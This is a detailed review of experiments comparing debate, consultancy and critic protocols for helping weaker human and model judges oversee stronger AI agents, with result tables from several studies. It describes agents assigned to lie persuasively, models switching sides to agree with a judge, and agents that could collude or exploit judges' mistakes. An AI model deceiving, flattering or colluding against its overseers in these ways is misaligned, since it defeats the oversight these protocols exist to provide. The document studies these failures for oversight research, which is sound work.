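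Debaters' replies to each other may matter less than the opposing evidence. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote each round simultaneously, so a one-round debate contained no replies, yet model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained on QuALITY, also found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, quotations from both sides helped but the arguments did not. Replies probably did help human judges, because in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had not adequately answered its opponent.

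### What if the judge lacks skill?

Irving and colleagues gave their agents hidden information in 2018 because no system then available could outthink a person at most tasks. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". This makes the judge's task easier in one respect, since a judge who lacks only information can recognise decisive evidence once it is shown. Anyone who reads that the ship's masters want to examine their captives understands at once why it matters, but a judge who lacks skill may see the decisive line of a proof or a program and not recognise it.

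Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to judge models of different ability. Stronger models were more accurate, and debate's advantage over consultancy grew with the strength of the judge. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, became markedly less accurate when a debate went beyond two rounds. If an opponent helps a judge only as far as the judge can follow the exchange, a ten-point gain for competent readers may shrink or disappear for less capable judges.

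Quotations also have no obvious counterpart in many subjects. Debaters can run a disputed program or point to experimental data in physics, but Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and patterns learned from a great many examples as knowledge that a few passages may not convey. Their debates needed only 3.5% of a story on average, whereas a doctor who senses that a scan looks wrong may have no similarly short excerpt to show.

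### The image experiments

Images allow a stricter test, because agents can search for the best possible moves against a given judge and can only show real evidence. In their 2018 digit game, Irving and colleagues compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels, so they did not test whether a single agent choosing all the pixels would have done as well. Their judge had also trained only on random pixels, so it had never seen pixels chosen to mislead it.

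Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which two debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. If one said that a spot was a cat's green eye, the other had to use their pixel to disprove this or effectively concede the point. They reported that lying was extremely difficult for experienced players, but ran no formal trial.

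A recent experiment fills both gaps in the digit game. Each image is divided into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, sees only four. In consultancy, one agent names a class, such as the digit 7, and picks all four cells. In debate, an opponent picks two of them. The agent chooses which class to name, so the main measure is how often it names the true one. The experiment uses handwritten digits, items of clothing and colour photographs, each in the original form and in a version that removes simple statistical differences between the classes.

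They began with a judge trained on random cells, as in 2018, and let the agents search every possible move. The agent named the true class more often under debate than under consultancy on all six sets of images, by 5 to 23 percentage points. When they gradually strengthened a consultant that had started by picking cells at random, it named the true class less and less often, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding on persuasive consultants and extends it, because these consultants chose their own answers, so forcing half of them to lie can't explain the decline.

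However, the opponent added little information. Averaging the judge's output over all possible sets of four cells, with nobody selecting evidence, did almost as well as debate. On the original digits, this average picked the true class 93.5% of the time, compared with about 95% for debate. The opponent mainly stopped the agent from finding the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge.

The experimenters then trained a separate judge for each protocol, using the cells that agents would choose against that judge. Under both protocols, agents searched 1,296 possible selections per image. A consultant chose the best of 1,296 sets of four cells, while in a two-turn debate the agent considered 36 pairs of cells and its opponent considered 36 replies to each. These searches covered a small part of the possible moves, so play was only roughly optimal.

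Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when the judge also saw which class the agent had named. On the original digits, the agent was right about 94% of the time under both consultancy and the best version of debate. On the altered clothing images, it was right 75.5% of the time under consultancy and 76.2% under the best version of debate. Debates in which the agents took turns revealing single cells scored 5 to 10 points lower than consultancy on both sets. Hiding from the judge which agent had revealed which cell made little difference, so the trained judges hardly used the fact that one agent was opposing the other. They mostly accepted the agent's claim, and the agent usually told the truth because the judge had learned to mark down claims that the cells showed to be false.

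This result casts some doubt on whether the opponent was the reason debate won in the story experiments. Khan and colleagues' model judge had no training in how consultants behave and accepted nearly all of their answers. A judge that had learned what good evidence for a true answer usually looks like could count anything weaker against the consultant, and might close much of the gap without an opponent. The results with human judges suggest that a little practice is not enough. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every session so that they could learn from mistakes, and debate still led by ten points.

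The image game also differs from the story experiments in ways that favour consultancy. A few random cells often reveal what a picture shows, but a few random lines from a story rarely answer a question about its plot. The consultant couldn't add a misleading explanation to its cells, and the opponent's two cells counted towards the same limit of four. Training such a judge also takes thousands of images with correct labels. For questions nobody can yet answer, an overseer would have to train the judge on easier questions and hope that the same warning signs appear when a consultant lies about harder ones.

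## Does an opponent help a weaker judge who sees the whole task?

An opponent can help a judge who hasn't read the story just by quoting it. If the judge already sees the whole task, the opponent can only point out something the judge might have noticed or worked out alone, such as the words "of what is left" in the bakery problem. Whether that helps depends on how well the judge recognises a sound objection. In the broadest experiment, debate hardly improved on a judge working alone. In a later experiment it helped considerably, but only with some pairs of models.

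### Nine collections of questions and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a broad test in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine collections. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Three collections came with a text that only the agents could read. In five others, the judge saw everything the agents saw. Those five covered school and university subjects, arithmetic word problems, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth contained college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

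Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultants and debaters in the main runs. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small Google model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images. Kenton and colleagues published the accuracies as charts, so the table gives directions and p-values.

| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
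|---|---|---|
| Three collections with a hidden text | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B |
| Five text collections with nothing hidden | Better | Better with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1); worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| One collection with images | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Random consultancy is a weak baseline, so the comparison with a judge working alone matters more. On the five text collections, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with a debate than alone. That result could be luck, because even if debate made no difference, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

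Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. They conclude that debate helped only slightly or not at all. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is consistent with these mixed results.

To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often found the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

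Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech did not significantly change their accuracy. Their accuracy fell or stayed the same when they had to reason in writing before giving a verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this step led weak judges to rely on their own reasoning and disregard the debaters' better reasoning.

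They also suspected that the judges lacked practice, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. The forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes training judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The training did not help either, and the experimenters presumed that the judge had learned to ignore the debates. They found a significant improvement over their baseline elsewhere in the study, but of only 5 to 6 percentage points.

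### What happens when the agent chooses the wrong answer?

Debate looks better in the open-role results, where the agent defends the answer it chooses. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge and on 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second agent had to argue the other side, judges accepted right answers a little less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

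Adding an opponent can make the judge less accurate while improving the agent's incentive. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong. In a debate, the same judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. If the agent is right 84% of the time, the judge is 77% accurate with consultancy and 74% accurate with debate. But consultancy rewards right and wrong answers equally, whereas debate rewards right answers 25 percentage points more often. These acceptance rates are invented, but Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Open debate did not make judges more accurate than open consultancy, and it made weaker judges less accurate, even though they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

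Judges rejected wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues say the likely reason is that questions an agent gets wrong are harder than average, for the judge as well as the agent. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore make judges look better at catching mistakes than they would be in training, where most wrong answers would be on hard questions.

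Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters by how often they convinced Gemini 1.5 Pro in one-round debates. All five were more convincing when they defended the truth. On the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters differed little in how persuasive they were, and the judge's accuracy varied little between them. Khan and colleagues had found that judges who couldn't see the story were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but there was much less sign of that link here.

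### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues got larger gains in 2026 with a critic that was free to agree with the proposer. No agent had to defend an answer it thought wrong, which also made consultancy a stronger baseline. The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a correct program must pass hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

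The judge always saw the problem and the proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution in two speeches. In debate, the critic first gave an assessment, then both agents made two speeches. The judge could not ask questions in either protocol.

| Agent / judge | Task | Solved alone: agent / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy / debate | Correct solutions accepted: consultancy / debate |
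|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 61% / 33% | 95% / 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 49% / 22% | 99% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 70% / 47% | 96% / 99% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 42% / 42% | 93% / 95% |
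| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 38% / 43% | 84% / 88% |

Debate raised macro-F1, which weights correct and wrong solutions equally, by 14 to 16 points with three pairs of models, although a different prompt reduced one of these gains to 7 points. Debate had no detectable effect with the other two pairs, and the intervals exclude gains above about four points.

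Elasky and colleagues count false positives as a share of all verdicts, and by that measure debate reduced them by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three pairs where it helped. Dividing the errors by the number of wrong or correct solutions gives the approximate acceptance rates in the table. The figures for the last pair are the least certain, because its consultancy run included extra problems.

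The average reward advantage of a correct solution (the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions) rose from 0.50 under consultancy to 0.78 under debate for the Gemini pair. It rose from 0.34 to 0.62 for the larger Qwen pair and from 0.26 to 0.52 for the Opus pair. In all three pairs, the agent earned much less reward for false answers when there was a critic, and no less for true ones.

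The proposer's defence of its own solution did not have this effect. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it accepted about 65% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones. After reading the defence, it accepted more of both, 96% and 70%. It made fewer mistakes overall because most solutions were correct, but the average advantage of a correct solution hardly changed, from 0.25 to 0.26.

One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked nodes, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, because the root's subtree has three nodes and each of the two leaves counts as one. The proposer's program rejected only totals below three. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement,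 found that the program handled them correctly, and accepted it. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of three, a case that neither agent had worked through, and saw that the program built a tree with a total of five.

### When is a critic useful?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check what the critic says, instead of taking it on trust and summarising it.

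The next table compares the five pairs. The macro-F1 scores are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published. The checking rate is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program or testing a counterexample.

| Agent / judge | Macro-F1: critic / judge seeing only the solution | Judge checks without a critic: solution only / consultancy | Judge checks with a critic: one critique / full debate |
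|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 / 0.66 | 94% / 99% | 97% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 / 0.74 | 78% / 88% | 100% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.74 / 0.62 | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 67% / 82% | 16% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 / 0.73 | 61% / 67% | 25% / 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge nearly always checked. In the other two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less often after a critic had spoken.

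In one gpt-oss debate, the judge failed to check the program's output properly. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misstated the program's output. The judge then wrote in a table of test cases that the program printed 1 for zero, citing a special case that was not in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

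The benefit depends on the critic knowing something about the solution that the judge does not. In all five pairs, the agent model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so this can't explain why only three pairs benefited.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic's verdict would have scored about as well, so the scores alone do not show that checking was necessary. In the other two pairs, copying the critic would have barely raised the judge's score or would have lowered it, so the first condition alone could explain their null results.

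In all five pairs, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results cannot settle whether checking matters, let alone establish a general law. To separate the conditions, an experimenter would have to give a judge that rarely checks, such as gpt-oss-20B, a much better critic. If the judge still gained nothing, that would be good evidence that checking matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* notes that the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so some other ability could explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

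The checking rates also depend on a single reviewer, a Claude Opus model, whose labels no person had verified. One of the judges it reviewed was also an Opus model. For the programming tasks, each rate comes from 51 to 89 verdicts, with a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. The fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is much too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences in the table could be.

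Checking would matter more if the critic had something to gain by misleading the judge. The prompts for the programming tasks described the exchange as a collaborative review and instructed the critic to agree if the solution was reasonable. Neither agent had been trained to win. The experiment therefore measures the value of a usually honest second opinion from a stronger model, not that of the zero-sum contest in Irving and colleagues' theory.

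Even this cooperative critic sometimes invented flaws. It wrongly rejected a correct puzzle solution in at most 1.7% of debates, but a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7%. In one case it traced a program but skipped a step that reduced a counter, so it got the wrong output. It repeated the same trace even after the proposer pointed out the omission. Elasky and colleagues think such errors are easier to believe in programming because the judge cannot run the code, whereas an invented puzzle rule has to fit several example grids.

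### One critique is enough

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and that assessment agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round was as good as three.

A single critique also uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). For the larger Qwen pair, it took about 31,000 per problem, compared with 38,000 for consultancy and 60,000 for a full debate. Someone who wants one verdict per solution could therefore leave out the speeches. This may not be true in training, where agents could learn to use a rebuttal better than prompted models do.

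Elasky and colleagues tested whether the judge could have gained as much from simply hearing more argument. In a version of the programming tasks, two consultants solved each problem separately and defended their own solutions, and the judge assessed both. Macro-F1 was 2.1 points higher than with a single consultant for the larger Qwen pair, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and 5.6 points lower for the smaller pair (p = 0.003). Adding a second consultant therefore did not help the judge as much as adding a critic did. Elasky and colleagues call this test preliminary, and they did not run it on the puzzles.

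### How much depends on the prompt and the judge?

Debate's 14-point lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to treat the proposer's defence as biased, work through an example, look for a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and asked for new verdicts on the same transcripts. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 after debate. This reduced debate's lead to 7.3 points, a figure they consider more reliable.

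The original instructions were meant to make the judge careful, but they seem to have encouraged it to invent faults. In one case, both agents correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it, claiming it would write to position −1 of a list, which the previous line of code had ruled out.

For gpt-oss-20B, removing the instructions lowered macro-F1 in both consultancy and debate, partly because the model produced more verdicts that the software could not read. Debate still gave this pair no advantage. Elasky and colleagues did not try the shorter prompt on the puzzles, so the 14- and 16-point gains there may also depend on the prompt's wording.

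Replacing the judge had a larger effect than changing the prompt. When Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the agents, judged the original transcripts with the original prompt, macro-F1 rose to 0.81 after consultancy and stayed at 0.84 after debate. Debate's lead shrank to 3.3 points, and with the shorter prompt as well, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The critic's advantage mostly disappeared when the judge was as capable as the critic. This supports the first condition better than the comparison of five pairs does, because the debates were the same and only the judge had changed.

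The choice of problems matters too. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another collection of programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako found a false positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They attribute this to faulty problems and tests. In one problem, the instructions included both the first and last dates of a range, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both agents wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them. This counted as a false positive because the programs failed the faulty test.

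A later review, mostly automated, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so faulty tasks are a plausible explanation for debate's poor results. But the researchers began looking for faults after seeing those results, and they have not published a new comparison on the corrected tasks. The results that favour debate come from problems with unusually reliable answer keys, which research proposals and experimental plans do not have.

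### What if the gap becomes much wider?

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a larger gap between critic and judge made debate more useful, but the gap can also become too wide for the judge to cope with. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the performance of models of different ability, measured by chess-style Elo ratings. They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where trusted models oversee stronger ones, which become the trusted models for the next step. For a gap of 400 points, which in chess means that the stronger player should score about 91%, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. The estimated rate fell further when the overseen system was even stronger.

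These percentages come from a mathematical model of oversight, so they depend on the fitted curves holding for stronger systems. They are still a reason not to assume that a critic much stronger than the judge would help more than the critics in the Qwen, Gemini and Opus pairs did.

### Could the agents settle the dispute themselves?

When the judge is too weak to decide between two arguments, the agents might do better to resolve their disagreement first. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with one such method, called disagreement resolution. Two agents start with different answers, one of them right. In each turn, they identify the point their disagreement depends on and examine the arguments about it, and then each agent keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

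Averaged over the three sets of expert-level questions, two pairs of agents and two weak judges, the accuracies were:

| What the judge had | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both agents | 57.0% |
| A disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, agents and judge, and in eight of these the 95% interval excluded zero. Its average lead over debate was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as agents, but only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Jiang and colleagues also tried a stronger judge with this second pair. Disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each set of questions, but trailed debate by about 3 to 4 points with the two stronger judges.

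The judge contributed very little to these results. The agents agreed on at least 96% of the questions in each set, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the agents had agreed on the correct answer, and they failed to do so on more than a third of the questions. Always choosing the answer of whichever agent was usually right would have given 64.6% accuracy on average, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved.

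Jiang and colleagues assume that the agents follow instructions and reason in good faith. That assumption may suit someone who wants an answer from honest advisers, but it is a poor basis for a reward. If agents were rewarded whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, they could collude, as Irving and colleagues feared, and a judge like GPT-4o mini would reward almost any lie they agreed on.

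## Do prior beliefs change which protocol works better?

When a judge already has an opinion, an agent can win approval by agreeing with it. In supervised judging, the judge's prior opinion determines the whole reward. The other protocols let an agent try to change the judge's mind, so their value depends partly on how often arguments for the truth succeed. Agents may also have opinions, or at least consistent answers, which could affect how well they argue for the other side.

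### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate and consultancy using judges with known beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones.

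GPT-4o played the agents. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not open either. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned the agents over three rounds, then answered again. Each protocol had 448 usable sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
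| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same gap that Michael et al. and Khan et al. had found with human judges. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy seemed to lower accuracy for mainstream judges and raise it for sceptical ones, so debate's lead was 15 points in the first group and 5 in the second. However, a test of whether the lead depended on belief gave a p-value of 0.13, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

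The comparison probably favours debate somewhat, because the debate judges were more practised and perhaps more careful. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, calculated here from a single probability, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After questioning a consultant, judges would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time.

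### When the judge starts out wrong

Mainstream and sceptical judges began with almost the same accuracy, so their general views are a poor guide to which claims they got wrong. Splitting the sessions by the judge's first answer is more informative. The percentages below, calculated from the published results, show how often judges ended up accepting an answer that an agent had defended, when it was true and when it was false.

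| Judge's first answer | Protocol | True answer accepted | False answer accepted | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Consultancy | 90% | 51% | 39 points |
| Right | Debate | 85% | 15% | 70 points |
| Wrong | Consultancy | 75% | 81% | −6 points |
| Wrong | Debate | 45% | 55% | −10 points |

When judges initially believed the correct answer, both protocols rewarded truth, but debate rewarded it much more. Consultants who argued against a correct answer persuaded the judge about half the time, compared with 15% of the time for debaters.

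When judges started out wrong, neither protocol rewarded the agent for correcting them. Consultants who agreed with the mistake kept the judge's support in 81% of sessions, while truthful consultants won the judge over in 75%. Debaters who defended the mistake won 55% of the time. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither suggests that truth had an advantage. Debate's whole lead in accuracy came from judges who were right at the start and stayed right.

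An agent that couldn't tell which judges were mistaken would still do best to tell the truth, which on average earned 21 points more than lying in consultancy and 40 points more in debate. An agent that could predict a judge's opinion, perhaps from earlier verdicts, could earn at least as much by confirming the judge's mistakes as by telling the truth.

### Judges with weaker opinions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, covers less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each of its 507 participants judged only one session, in one of five arrangements. Claude Opus 4.5 played the agents.

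The researchers first asked about a general belief, then about a specific claim that followed from it. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false answer in this case was that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Each agent's arguments had to be consistent with the general belief behind its assigned answer.

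| Protocol and judge's general belief | People | Accuracy before → after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% → 70.2% | 1.0 |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% → 44.4% | 0.163 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% → 58.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% → 34.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 1.0 |

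After correction for the number of tests, only the overall gain from debate was significant. The 24-point gain among people with a mistaken general belief means that 20 of 45 people were right instead of 9, a difference of only 11 people.

The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Guessing is a poor explanation for the gain, because 19 people corrected a wrong answer and only four abandoned a right one. If people had been guessing, a second guess would have brought them closer to 50%, but it would also have made many correct answers wrong.

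The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy differed by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. The changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, with a margin of about 17 before correcting for multiple tests. Consultancy raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy did not improve.

Debate improved accuracy overall, but it again often failed to correct judges who started out wrong. Of the 54 judges whose first answer was false, 35 (65%) still gave it after the debate, so the lying agent won those debates.

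### Should judges vote or talk it over?

Voting worked better than discussion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers afterward formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The groups' majority verdicts rose from 43.1% to 62.5% correct, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of individual judges were right after a debate. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time. When 127 people discussed their verdicts in small groups, accuracy hardly changed (63.0% to 62.2%), but confidence rose. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to agree, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from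 different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the gain.

### Can model judges stand in for people?

Model judges gave mixed results on the same kinds of claims. The researchers tested them first with no assigned belief, then with instructions to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for five of the models.

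| Judge | No assigned belief | Correct belief assigned | Mistaken belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

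When the judge had no assigned belief, debate significantly changed accuracy only for GPT-5.2, which improved (p = 0.044). Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, but the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Consultancy lowered Sonnet's accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so debate had no clear advantage with this judge.

The different starting points are one likely reason people and models responded differently. Before hearing any arguments, people were right about half the time, whereas these models were right at least 84% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. People could learn something new from a debate, but the models had little to learn from one and might be talked out of a correct answer. This explanation also fits Khan and colleagues' results, in which model judges gained a great deal from debates about stories they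 had not read.

Assigning a model a mistaken belief lowers its starting accuracy but doesn't remove its knowledge. The judge was instructed to answer authentically from the assigned viewpoint, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When GPT-5.2 became less accurate after a debate, it may have been following the first instruction more closely rather than finding the false argument more convincing. A person who has never heard of mirror-image molecules faces no such conflict between instructions and knowledge.

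Some model judges also strongly preferred whichever side they read first. With no assigned belief, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the truthful debater's arguments came first in each round, and 42.4% when they came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect with an assigned belief. An experiment with one judge and one order could therefore measure this preference instead of the quality of the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports similarly uneven results across model judges on code and logic.

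Rahman and colleagues compared people and models more directly by asking GPT-4o to judge the same claims under the same protocols. It was right in 69.8% of debates, almost the same as the human figure of 70.1%, but it reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so the model made only some of the same mistakes as people.

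Giving GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge did not solve this. Its accuracy in debates rose to 77–79%, but its agreement with the human judges was 66.1%, slightly lower than before. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as promising for automated oversight. It is a defect in a model meant to predict how people would judge, because an agent trained on human verdicts would learn to exploit human mistakes that GPT-4o may not make.

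When a model will give the reward, as in RLAIF, that same model is the right judge to use in the experiment. When people will give the reward, experiments with model judges can help choose which protocols to try, but the final comparison needs human judges. A substitute judge with the same average accuracy isn't enough, because equally accurate judges can reward different lies.

### When agents argue against their own answers

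Many of the same researchers had earlier studied the agents' opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave four models moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs, but acknowledge that this is a weak measure.

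Before each sequential debate or consultancy, each model was asked which side it wanted to defend. If the prompt described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, the model often switched to the judge's side. Without such a description, it rarely switched. This switching did not require training on a judge's verdicts. GPT-4o and o3 switched more often before a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before a consultancy, so expecting an opponent did not reliably discourage flattery.

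In simultaneous debates, each of the four models argued both sides. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not assigned an opinion. It found every model more persuasive when that model defended its own answer, and the same was true in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another plausible explanation is that the judge already tended to agree with the debaters. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a large part. If the debaters tended to share those beliefs, they would win more often when defending their own answers, even if they argued both sides equally well.

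A second test supports this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model for opposite sides of a question, without being told which side matched that model's own answer. It rated the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. The models apparently did not write worse when arguing against their own answers, although a model evaluator may reward elaborate writing that would not persuade a judge.

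### What a reluctant liar does to an experiment

These results matter for experiments that order an agent to defend a false answer. If the agent lies unconvincingly, the experiment will overstate the advantage of truth under either protocol. The comparison between protocols could be skewed in either direction, because whatever one debater loses, the other gains.

Suppose, with invented figures, that judges believe a truthful consultant 80% of the time and a willing liar 60% of the time, while the willing liar wins 30% of debates. Truth then has an advantage of 20 percentage points in consultancy and 40 in debate. The next table, also using invented figures, shows what happens if the liar is reluctant.

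| Liar | Believed in consultancy | Wins in debate | Advantage of truth: consultancy / debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 60% | 30% | 20 / 40 points | 20 points |
| Reluctant, equally weakened in both | 40% | 10% | 40 / 80 points | 40 points |
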